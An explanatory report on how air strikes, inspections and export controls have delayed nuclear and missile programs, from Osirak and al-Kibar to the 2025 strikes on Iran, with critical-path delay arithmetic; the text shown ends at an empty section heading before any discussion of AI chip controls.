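# How long strikes, sabotage, sanctions and export controls delay weapons programs, and what that implies for AI chip controls

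## How is delay to a weapons program measured?

Since the Second World War, governments have tried to keep rivals from acquiring nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and the computers that help to design both. They have bombed reactors and enrichment plants, sabotaged equipment, killed scientists, cut off trade, and refused export licences for machinery that a program could not easily make. Supporters of these measures usually claim that they delay a program, and officials and scholars often estimate the delay at anywhere from a few months to a decade. Since October 2022 the United States has applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence by restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Much of the vocabulary used to debate how long those restrictions have delayed China comes from the older debate about weapons programs.

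Nuclear programs have the longest record, and following the estimates takes a little physics.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Very few materials can sustain the necessary chain reaction, and the two that matter are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Fuel for an ordinary power reactor contains 3.5 to 5 percent, and weapon-grade uranium about 90 percent. Raising this share, called enrichment, is the main barrier on the uranium route because uranium-235 is hard to separate from the much more common uranium-238, which is almost identical chemically and physically.

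Most recent programs have enriched uranium with gas centrifuges, machines that spin a uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches very little, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades. Most of the work goes into raising natural uranium to 20 percent uranium-235. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) that relatively little more work would turn uranium at 20 or 60 percent into weapon-grade material. A state with a stock of 60 percent uranium has therefore already put in much of the time that enrichment takes, and it wouldn't have to repeat that work if its centrifuges were destroyed.

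On the plutonium route, a state irradiates uranium in a reactor, then extracts the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. The separation is easier than in uranium enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, which well-established chemistry can separate. But the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. The state must also first have a suitable reactor, which tends to be a single large building.

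Either material still has to go through weaponisation, which means turning it into metal, shaping it, and building a device that sets it off. In an implosion weapon, the type US officials think Iran once worked on, a shell of high explosive squeezes the core evenly until a chain reaction can sustain itself. Fitting the weapon onto a missile takes further work.

### Delay, lag, breakout and rebuilding

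Delay is the time between the date a program would have reached a stated capability without an intervention and the date it reaches that capability after one. The first date is counterfactual, so it can only be estimated.

A delay estimate depends on the "stated capability" as much as on the dates. Outside observers often estimate that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in six months to a year if it chose to. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, contrasts this with an internal Japanese government study that reportedly estimated three to five years. The longer estimate included the time to build a breeder reactor, expand a reprocessing plant and produce a prototype warhead small enough for a missile. The word "program" can also be ambiguous. In a Carnegie Endowment interview with the nuclear analyst James Acton, Jon Bateman pointed out that Iran's program has civilian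 and military parts, each with its own components, so anyone who claims to have set it back should say which part.

Lag, unlike delay, is how far one side is behind the leader at a given moment, whatever the cause. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, a lag of four years behind the United States. American secrecy may have caused some of that lag, but Soviet scientists had also started late in a country at war, and the size of the lag doesn't show how much of it was due to secrecy.

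Breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts that amount at about 25 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium and excludes weaponisation from the breakout time. The amount is similar to the "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that this is the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The agency uses it to help decide how often to inspect, but people often mistake it for the minimum a bomb requires. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kilograms and the US Department of Energy uses 4. A plant running at a steady rate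 makes half the material in roughly half the time, so the choice of convention can change a breakout estimate considerably.

Rebuilding time is the time needed to restore what an attack destroyed. It may well be longer than the delay to a weapon, because a large program has much more capacity than it needs to make one bomb. It can also be shorter, because a program can rebuild a hall long before it replaces the people who knew how to run the old one. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed" (carried by the Miami Herald, 2026). A program can also lose its suppliers. France refused to keep helping Iraq's program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*.

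Much public dispute comes from mixing these quantities up. In the summer of 2025, two weeks after American bombers hit Iran's enrichment sites, Mark Cancian and Chris Park tried to sort out the quarrel in CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*. They separated five things that commentators were running together:

1. Was the American strike a great technical achievement?
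2. How much damage did the whole US and Israeli campaign do to the program?
3. How effective were the American strikes in particular?
4. Does Iran keep enough material and equipment to produce a weapon?
5. Could Iran rebuild the program on some timeline, if it wanted to?

Cancian and Park assessed the damage by rebuilding time, meaning how long Iran would need to get back to where it was, and found the damage significant. In May 2025 Iran had been running over a hundred cascades of roughly 160 to 180 centrifuges each, and restoring them all would be slow and expensive. Producing a weapon would take less time, since Iran would need only some surviving or new centrifuges and the uranium it had already enriched. So two officials can both be telling the truth when one reports years of damage and the other warns of a bomb within a year.

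Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The rival estimates of 2025, which ranged from a few months to "many years", also reflected a dispute about whether Iran could still reach its enriched uranium. But even before the strikes, US and Israeli intelligence were timing different weapons. According to CSIS, US intelligence estimated that Iran would need one to two weeks to enrich the uranium and at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. Both expected the enrichment to be quick.

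### The critical path

Delay to a weapons program is not proportional to the damage done, because some steps have to wait for others and some can go on side by side. The chain of dependent steps that takes longest, which planners call the critical path, sets the earliest finishing date. A step outside that chain has slack, meaning time it can lose before it delays the program.

Suppose a fictional program needs 24 more months to produce its bomb material. Weaponisation runs in parallel and takes 12 months. Final assembly takes 6 months and cannot start until both are done. The bomb is then 24 + 6 = 30 months away, and weaponisation has 12 months of slack.

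| What happens | Material ready | Weaponisation ready | Bomb ready | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | month 24 | month 12 | month 30 | none |
| Weaponisation loses 10 months | month 24 | month 22 | month 30 | none |
| Material loses 10 months | month 34 | month 12 | month 40 | 10 months |
| Material loses 10 months, but a hidden second plant can supply it by month 30 | month 30 | month 12 | month 36 | 6 months |

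In this case, an attack on the weaponisation laboratories does not delay the bomb, but it uses up 10 of the 12 months of slack. A further setback of 5 months in the laboratories would push their finishing date to month 27 and delay the bomb by 3 months. Delays to different parts of the program also do not simply add up. If the attacker delays the material and weaponisation by 10 months each, the total delay is 10 months, not 20.

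Iran is a real example of the same arithmetic. The 2015 nuclear agreement capped Iran's enrichment, which kept breakout time at a year or more. US intelligence estimated that weaponisation would take a year and assumed that Iran could work on it while enriching uranium, so a bomb was about a year away. After the United States left the agreement and Iran expanded its enrichment, breakout time fell to as little as one week by March 2022. But a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service the following month that weaponisation would still take about a year. By these estimates, Iran was no closer to a bomb in 2022 than in 2015, and an attack that lengthened breakout from one week to six months would not have delayed its first weapon. This conclusion depends on the one-year estimate for weaponisation. In March 2023 Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, testified that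 Iran would need only "several months" to produce a weapon, without explaining his assumptions. The less time weaponisation takes, the smaller the setback to enrichment needed to delay a first weapon.

Disrupting a task off the critical path can delay a project more than disrupting one on it. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which disrupting any single critical task delays the project by two weeks. Another task, off the critical path, has two weeks of slack, but disrupting it delays that task by six weeks and so delays the project by four.

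Brown and colleagues' larger model has about 200 tasks and lets the state building the bomb respond to disruption by spending more to speed up tasks or by switching enrichment methods. Without disruption, the fictional state finishes in 260 weeks. If the attacker delays two well-chosen tasks and the state never notices, the project takes 356 weeks. If the state knows exactly what is coming and replans everything, it takes 348. Adapting saves only 8 weeks, largely because the attacker can delay a step that every enrichment method in the model shares. If the state buys its highly enriched uranium, the bomb still takes 208 weeks, because so much other work runs alongside enrichment. These results only demonstrate the model's logic, because Brown and colleagues chose the length of each disruption, which a real planner would have to guess.

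### Where the estimates come from

After an attack, the quickest estimates come from damage assessment, which uses satellite pictures of craters and debris, seismic readings, agents' reports, and engineering models of what a given bomb does to a given structure. This works fairly well for buildings above ground. Cancian and Park at CSIS wrote that the assessment "must be speculative" for underground halls, and that a state which knows analysts are watching may stage what they see. Allies can also weigh the evidence differently. Israel reportedly had operatives in Iran in 2025, while US and IAEA analysts may have relied more on satellites and seismic data. A count of broken machines can overstate a setback, but it can also understate one because it leaves out lost know-how and frightened staff.

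Production records and inspectors' data are better evidence where they exist. An analyst can calculate breakout time directly from the number of centrifuges and the size and enrichment level of the uranium stock. But these data cover only what inspectors are allowed to see. In Iran, inspectors could no longer monitor centrifuge manufacture from 2021, and the International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew all its inspectors after the June 2025 strikes.

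The fullest reconstructions of a weapons program come years later, from documents and from the people who did the work. A history of Iraq's bomb-material program on the website exportcontrols.info draws on IAEA reports, Iraqi documents and declarations, its author's time as an inspector, and interviews with Iraqis and with Germans who had helped them. But participants have reputations to protect, and records from a dictatorship have their own distortions. Sagan notes that the culture of fear in Saddam Hussein's Iraq led laboratory officials to exaggerate their progress. Someone who believes those officials will think the program was closer to a bomb than it was, and will overestimate the effect of whatever interrupted it.

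Comparison across countries is the remaining method, and the only one that gives any evidence of what an undisturbed program would have done. Sagan reproduces a 2005 survey by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, which found that 18 countries had taken an interest in centrifuges and 7 had succeeded in producing material with them, after 14 years on average. He doubts that such averages apply to other programs, because they mix advanced industrial states with poor ones, and early programs with later ones that faced tighter export controls. Engineering models have a similar problem. The model behind Brown and colleagues' work draws on American experience, which Sagan thinks could bias it in either direction, since a new nuclear state may lack American competence but may also skip American standards of testing and safety. Programs also differ in urgency. Egypt's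 Gamal Abdel Nasser started a weapons program in the 1960s but gave it little money, partly because an ally of a rival ran it.

That last example shows the most serious problem with the counterfactual, which is that a program's undisturbed finishing date depends on how much its leaders want a weapon, and they may not have decided whether to build one. According to US assessments, Iran halted its weapons program in 2003 and was not building a bomb in the spring of 2025. If those assessments are right, a claim that an attack delayed Iran's bomb by two years must mean something like "the attack would have caused a two-year delay if Iran had decided to build a bomb that day". If Iran was never going to build one, the delay is strictly undefined.

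The people who produce the estimates also have an interest in the result. A leader who orders a strike has a reason to call it decisive, and an official who wants another strike has a reason to call the last one inadequate. In August 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's preliminary assessment, which was leaked, had found that the strikes on Iran set its nuclear program back only a few months, after President Trump had declared the program obliterated. *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of damage from Iran strikes* (Marshall Independent, 2025) reported that this and other dismissals could discourage analysts from reaching unwelcome conclusions. That is some reason for caution about later official estimates.

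Hidden facilities more predictably lead analysts to overestimate the delay. An analyst who doesn't know about the second plant in the table above will report a delay of 10 months when the true figure is 6. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that the United States and its allies had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants during the 1991 Gulf War because they did not know which ones existed or where they were. The official one-year breakout figure for Iran was deliberately based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared sites, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

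The programs that states attack are not a random sample, so the delays measured in those cases may not be typical. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which governments struck, or seriously considered striking, another state's nuclear sites. Attacks were more likely when the attacker thought its rival might use the weapon or behave aggressively in other ways, and they usually followed a history of violent conflict. Such a target may be unusually determined, and if so, it will recover faster than a typical program. But attackers also prefer targets they can destroy. The two programs Israel had bombed in peacetime by 2012, Iraq's and Syria's, had each concentrated their facilities in one place, which would tend to make recovery slower. There are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

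## How long did air strikes delay programs before 2025?

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad, usually called Osirak, before it had started up. Several scholars who have reexamined the evidence doubt that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons program much, and some think it sped the program up. Supporters of preventive strikes have long cited the raid as proof that bombing can stop a nuclear program. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's bomb by up to 15 years, and Iraq still had no nuclear weapon when the United States and its allies attacked in January 1991.

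### What Osirak could have produced

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA inspections of their nuclear sites. In the mid-1970s it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a "swimming-pool" research reactor, whose core is surrounded by ordinary water that leaves few neutrons to make plutonium. To get a useful amount, Iraq would have had to place extra uranium in or around the core, leave it there to absorb neutrons, and then separate out the plutonium.

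Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The table divides two amounts by each estimate: 5 kilograms, which Reiter says the most sophisticated bomb design requires, and 8 kilograms, the IAEA's planning figure.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg | Time to make 8 kg |
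|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 15 months | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 7.5 months | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg | 2.5 months | 4 months |

The Congressional Research Service was the most sceptical, estimating shortly after the raid that Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to collect enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection. The CIA thought a blanket of uranium around the core could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but strongly doubted that Iraq could install one without the French or the IAEA noticing.

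Evading the inspections would have been hard. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, with cameras probably running in between. To make plutonium for a single weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods, some weighing 20 kilograms, in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. They would also have had to falsify the operating records and explain why the reactor was using so much fuel. France supplied the fuel and had pledged to cut it off if Iraq misused the reactor. It was also moving towards a new fuel, Caramel, enriched to only 7 percent, which was less suited to making plutonium and useless for a bomb. But France had already sent Iraq about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent.

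Some critics, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, thought Iraq could have cheated anyway. Iraq had kept inspectors out for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and could have blinded the cameras with a wartime blackout. Reiter answers that French technicians stayed on the site in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear physicist who had once described ways around the inspections, conceded in 2003 that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor". The case for the inspections is weaker for the end of the decade, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until 1989. In August 1990 Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists to seize fuel under IAEA inspection, so he was willing to break the rules openly when he wanted a bomb badly enough.

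Iraq also lacked a plant to separate the plutonium. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, points out that Iraq had made no move to build one by 1981, which he thinks made destroying the reactor "practically superfluous". Italy had supplied shielded laboratory cells in which Iraq could have separated plutonium, but foreign technicians worked near those too.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who interviewed Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion, questions whether Osirak was meant to supply a bomb. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she writes that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain know-how it would need if it later acquired a better, uninspected one. The evidence is mixed. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear physicist, whom Reiter quotes, called producing bomb plutonium there "delusional", and the Iraqi government denied ever intending it. But Iraqi scientists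 had calculated the reactor's maximum plutonium output in 1979, and according to Hamza, Saddam ordered them that December to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the raid deprived Iraq of training, and the plutonium estimates in the table hardly matter.

### Iraq's secret program, 1981 to 1991

In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq built a second program in places they did not inspect. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their plants, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the frame standing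 for quick repair.

The new program enriched uranium. The former UN inspector David Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Jafar called the raid a good catalyst and said the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without it. Iraqi officials had a motive to say this, since it presents their bomb program as a response to Israeli aggression, but the timing supports their account. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, also found that the loss of the reactor, and Iraq's failure to replace it, pushed the Iraqis towards a more clandestine enrichment effort (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2005).

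Iraqi planners first chose electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of uranium so that the lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. The main equipment was not on export control lists, and Iraqi engineers could build the prototypes themselves. But the method needed years of development and a lot of labour and uranium. Iraq did not contract for its first production plant, at Al Tarmiya, until 1987, and by August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule. Gaseous diffusion, the second choice, fared worse.

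The regime itself caused some of the delay. Scientists were afraid to admit failure, so unproductive projects went on too long, and officials obsessed with secrecy ruled out better methods. The program recovered somewhat after August 1987, when a group that had broken away from Jafar began working on gas centrifuges under Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Kamel's contacts led the group to German centrifuge experts, whose help between 1988 and 1990 was the key to its steady progress.

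Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The growth in staff is much better evidence of a larger effort than the 25-fold growth in money. Other sources support the later staff figure. NTI, an American nonprofit that tracks weapons programs, estimates about 7,000 for the atomic energy commission and the secret weapons organisation combined in the late 1980s, and the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The starting figure is less certain. *Bombs Won't Solve Iran* (Cirincione, 2005) gives about 500, relying on Hamza, whom Kamel called a professional liar and who, Albright came to think, had exaggerated his experiences. The sums of money are the least reliable. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built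 His Bomb*, early estimates put the whole program at about $5 billion and later ones at twice that, while Albright counts more than $1 billion for enrichment. A decade's total will also be far larger than an early budget even if yearly spending grows slowly.

How close Iraq had come by January 1991 depends on which bomb one has in mind. It was some years from one made with its own uranium:

- Al Tarmiya was not going to yield its first 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium before 1992, even if the plant worked well and Iraq could feed it with uranium that was already slightly enriched.
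- Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq's planned 1,000 centrifuges would be ready in 1993 or 1994. At the time it had one working centrifuge.
- Albright expected the centrifuges and the magnets together to have produced enough for two bombs by 1995.

The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) similarly expected a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

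Iraq was closer to a bomb made from imported uranium. In August 1990, just after the invasion of Kuwait, its leaders ordered a crash program to extract the highly enriched uranium from Iraq's inspected reactor fuel and build one weapon within six months. By mid-January 1991 the program was several months late, and Albright thinks Iraq would not have finished a device before that summer or the end of the year. The design was also about 120 centimetres across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile, which needed a warhead of 70 to 80 centimetres. Betts's claim that Iraq was "very close" nine years after the raid is right about a crude device of this kind but not about an arsenal. The fuel included the uranium France had sent for Osirak, so Israel's raid destroyed the reactor but left Iraq with some of the material for its quickest route to a bomb.

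### How long was the delay?

Iraq never built a nuclear weapon, so the date it would have had one after the raid is also a forecast. Suppose that without the Gulf War it would have had its first home-made bomb in about 1994, in the middle of the range that Jafar and Albright expected. The delay then depends on when Osirak would have led to a bomb without the raid, and estimates in 1981 varied widely. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of Israeli military intelligence, expected Iraq to need five to ten years to make the material for a bomb. Prime Minister Menachem Begin acted on a worst-case estimate of one to two years.

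| Forecast for the undisturbed program | First bomb without the raid | Implied delay, if the covert program had finished in 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin's worst case, 1 to 2 years | 1982–83 | 11 to 12 years |
| Saguy, 5 to 10 years | 1986–91 | 3 to 8 years |
| Congressional Research Service, 10 to 30 years | 1991–2011 | between a 3-year delay and a 17-year acceleration |

Barak's 15-year delay implies that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb in 1979, two years before the raid and before the reactor was ready. His figure makes sense only if the covert program would have finished much later than its managers expected, or if the figure includes the effects of the 1991 war and later inspections. Begin's worst case was for a finished bomb, but the forecasts by Saguy and the Congressional Research Service cover only the bomb material. If the weapon would have taken longer to finish than the material,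 the delays in those two rows would be shorter.

Evidence published since 1981 favours the longer forecasts. Iraq's war with Iran was draining money from the program, Jafar and another senior scientist had been imprisoned, and pipes leading to the reactor had flaws that would have cost about $25 million to repair. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* quotes Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the whole pursuit of a weapon was "directionless and disorganized" before the raid. A program in that state was unlikely to meet Begin's date or even the earlier end of Saguy's range.

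Tamsett, whom Reiter regards as the ablest defender of the raid, argues that it pushed Iraq from the plutonium route to uranium enrichment, where the program failed because of problems with supply, science and engineering. He takes Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid worked. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, partly agrees. She argues that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route but also triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Carpenter and Grufman (2011), in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*, summarise her as cautioning both camps and warning against using Iraq to predict the effects of an attack elsewhere.

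The slower route counts as a delay only if the faster one was open, and Reiter thinks it was not, because inspectors would have blocked plutonium at Osirak and a secret reactor would have taken too long. Iraq started planning a secret reactor in 1985, after France declined to rebuild Osirak, but the project never got past theoretical studies. Its designers were counting on pumps and heat exchangers salvaged from the bombed reactor. The best remaining case for the raid is that, with Osirak running, Iraqi engineers would have spent the 1980s learning from French colleagues how to operate a reactor, then built a better one of their own. That is possible, but they would have had to hide the second reactor from the French technicians working in Iraq.

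Iraq lost its French supply, though this may not have mattered much. France first said it would rebuild the reactor only with Caramel fuel and later shelved the project. Reiter suspects that France would have insisted on Caramel even without the raid, since François Mitterrand, who wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports, had become president the month before. Iraq found other suppliers for its later needs. A Yugoslav firm built its electromagnetic plant, West Germans supplied centrifuge technology, and Iraq bought specialised cameras and X-ray equipment from Japan and Germany.

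Reiter's last argument is that Iraq would probably have had no weapon by 1991 even if Osirak had survived. By then Iraqi scientists had still not fully solved the design of the explosive lenses, the neutron initiator that starts the chain reaction, or the conversion of uranium into bomb parts, and they would have needed nearly all of this for a plutonium bomb too. This assumes that weaponisation would have gone at the same pace if Osirak had survived. According to Albright, Iraq said it formally decided to build a weapon in 1988 because it expected to have its own enriched uranium within a few years. If Iraq had expected to have plutonium sooner, it might have made that decision sooner.

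Taken together, the evidence points to the raid causing little or no delay and leading to a larger, better-hidden program. Some defenders of the raid say a short delay was enough. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argues that it set Saddam back just far enough that he had no bomb for the Gulf War, after which he never got another chance. A two-year delay can become permanent if something ends the program in the meantime, but this program ended because Saddam chose to invade Kuwait, which nobody could have planned on in 1981.

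### The Gulf War and the inspectors

The 1991 Gulf War tested bombing on a far larger scale. Reiter's *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (2006) counts nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites over 43 days. It says the attacks generally hit their assigned targets, while Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* says many of the bombs missed. Either way, the planners' target list left out most of the nuclear program. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, later concluded that the campaign had "hit only a tiny fraction of the nuclear targets".

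The bombing stopped most activity in January 1991, including the crash program, but Iraq seems to have tried to resume parts of that program after the ceasefire. Inspections stopped it in May.

A UN Security Council resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its weapons programs and admit inspectors who could destroy what they found. The inspection teams were small. The IAEA's eighth inspection, that November, had 12 inspectors and 7 support staff, and its tasks included destroying enrichment equipment and preparing to take Soviet-made enriched fuel out of the country. Inspectors dismantled most of what the bombing had missed, but it took them years to learn how much there was. They found out about the crash program only after Kamel defected in August 1995 and Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of special steel, and enough carbon fibre for more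 than 1,000 centrifuges.

In 1993 the CIA estimated that Iraq could make enough material for a bomb in five to seven years if sanctions and inspections both ended. Before the war, Iraq had expected to need roughly two to four. Losing nearly all its known equipment had therefore added only a few years, because thousands of trained people were still there. The delay lasted much longer because Iraq could not restart unseen while inspectors were in the country.

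American and British forces struck Iraqi sites again in 1993 and 1998. Fuhrmann credits the 1993 missile attack on the Zaafaraniyah plant, which the Gulf War had left largely intact, with significantly curtailing the electromagnetic program. Reiter thinks Saddam had already abandoned that program after 1991, in which case the strike didn't delay it. The 1998 campaign hit only one site connected with the nuclear program, a plant with machine tools for centrifuges. The inspectors left at about the same time, and their monitoring ended that December.

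### Syria's al-Kibar reactor

The strongest case for a lasting effect is the Israeli strike of September 2007 on a reactor at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. Syria was building the reactor in secret with North Korean help and had not yet started it up. Syria did not retaliate or rebuild, and it bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. It had built no known replacement when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 17 years later.

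Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, makes the case for both attacks in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*. He accepts that, on engineering grounds, destroying a reactor should delay a determined state by only a few years. But later events kept both programs dormant for much longer. In Syria, the civil war that began in 2011 took up the regime's attention and money, and Islamic State later captured the area around the site. Yadlin argues that if the reactor had survived, the group might have obtained bomb material or even a weapon.

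That is a serious argument for the raid's value, but it doesn't mean the raid caused a 17-year delay, because the civil war would have disrupted a working reactor too. We can attribute most of the delay before 2011 to the raid, but we can't know where the program would have stood after that without it. It is also unclear how far Syria was from a weapon, since a reactor only makes the first ingredient.

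Unlike Iraq, Syria made no known second attempt. The Arms Control Association article, by the former US State Department official Bennett Ramberg, attributes this to Syria's lack of the scientific capacity to rebuild. Iraq in 1981 had experienced physicists and the money to hire thousands more, whereas Syria depended on North Korea. Israel also chose not to claim responsibility for the strike on Syria, which Yadlin thinks spared Assad the need to respond. After the Osirak raid, which Begin had announced, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter the Israelis with.

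### The wider record

Osirak and al-Kibar are the only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities in the data that the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps collected on attacks since 1941. Fuhrmann and Kreps examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, counting any use of force by a state against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program if the purpose was to delay the bomb. They judged an attack successful if it set back the target's ability to build a bomb, so hitting a building that the program could spare would not count as a success. For normal construction times of nuclear plants, they drew on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory survey that Sagan also used. They also looked for indirect effects, such as frightened suppliers.

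Fuhrmann and Kreps found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. Iran, for instance, did only minor damage when it hit Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded. The Allies also attacked the heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway during wartime, but Germany's bomb project was probably too far behind for this to have changed much. The finding about peacetime strikes rests on two cases, Iraq and Syria, and scholars dispute one of them. The data can't separate the effect of peacetime from whatever else the two had in common, which may be why Fuhrmann and Kreps put so much weight on the conditions behind each result.

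They name three factors: the target had concentrated its work in one place, the attacker knew where that place was, and the program needed foreign helpers whom the attack could frighten away. Fuhrmann's survey adds that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of a weapon when Israel struck.

The British raid on Peenemünde in August 1943 met two of these conditions but still caused only a short delay. Peenemünde, on Germany's Baltic coast, was the German army's main centre for developing the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. British intelligence had identified it, and on the night of August 17 nearly 600 bombers attacked the laboratories, workshops and scientists' houses. The bombs killed Walter Thiel, who led the work on the rocket's engine, and several hundred foreign labourers in a nearby camp. German estimates put the delay at about four to eight weeks, and British histories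 commonly give at least two months. The army had finished drawings and surviving engineers, and it didn't depend on foreign suppliers. It moved mass production into tunnels in the Harz mountains, where concentration camp prisoners built the missiles. The first V-2s hit Paris and London in September 1944, more than a year after the raid. For much of that year the designers were still trying to stop the rockets breaking up in flight, so some of the time lost at Peenemünde may not have delayed the first launches.

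The delay from bombing a reactor is hard to measure because the attack has to come years before the program could produce a weapon. Bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material, so a reactor is a safe target only before it starts up. At that stage, both the evidence of what the program would have become and the legal and political justification for a strike are weakest. Such targets may also become rarer. The History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes a thesis that called the 1981 raid a one-time benefit for Israel, because later programs would disperse and harden their sites.

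## How far did the 2025 and 2026 strikes set Iran back?

By 2025 Iran had the kind of dispersed, hardened program that the thesis on Osirak predicted. It enriched uranium at Natanz and at Fordow, a plant deep underground, and stored much of it at Isfahan. Israel and the United States bombed all three sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in February 2026. US intelligence estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a bomb before the first campaign and nine months to a year after it. As of May 2026, the second campaign had not changed that estimate. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran can check these figures on the ground.

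### What Iran had in June 2025

Iran had installed 126 centrifuge cascades by May 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* (July 2025). The cascades were spread very unevenly.

| Plant | Cascades | What it made |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz, main plant, underground | 102, of which 83 were running | uranium at about 5 percent |
| Fordow, deep underground | 16, of which 13 were running | 166 kg at 60 percent in the last quarter |
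| Natanz, pilot plant, above ground | most of the rest | 19 kg at 60 percent in the last quarter |

Fordow had about an eighth of Iran's cascades but made nine-tenths of its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The number of centrifuges an attack destroys is therefore a poor guide to how much it delays a bomb.

The IAEA reported in late May 2025 that Iran had 408 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. By June 13, the day the bombing began, the stock had grown to more than 440 kilograms, or over ten of the IAEA's "significant quantities", according to a statement by Britain, France and Germany to the agency's board (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025). One bomb would take roughly 44 kilograms. At its pace in the last quarter before the bombing, Iran was adding enough for about four more bombs every three months.

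The Arms Control Association estimated that Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one bomb within days and for ten within weeks. A crude device would then have taken some months to build, and a warhead for a ballistic missile a year or more. Iran had been this close for over a year. The United States, Israel and the IAEA had produced no evidence that Iran had decided to go further. Inspectors visited Natanz and Fordow often enough to notice if Iran started enriching to weapon grade there.

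### What the attackers hit

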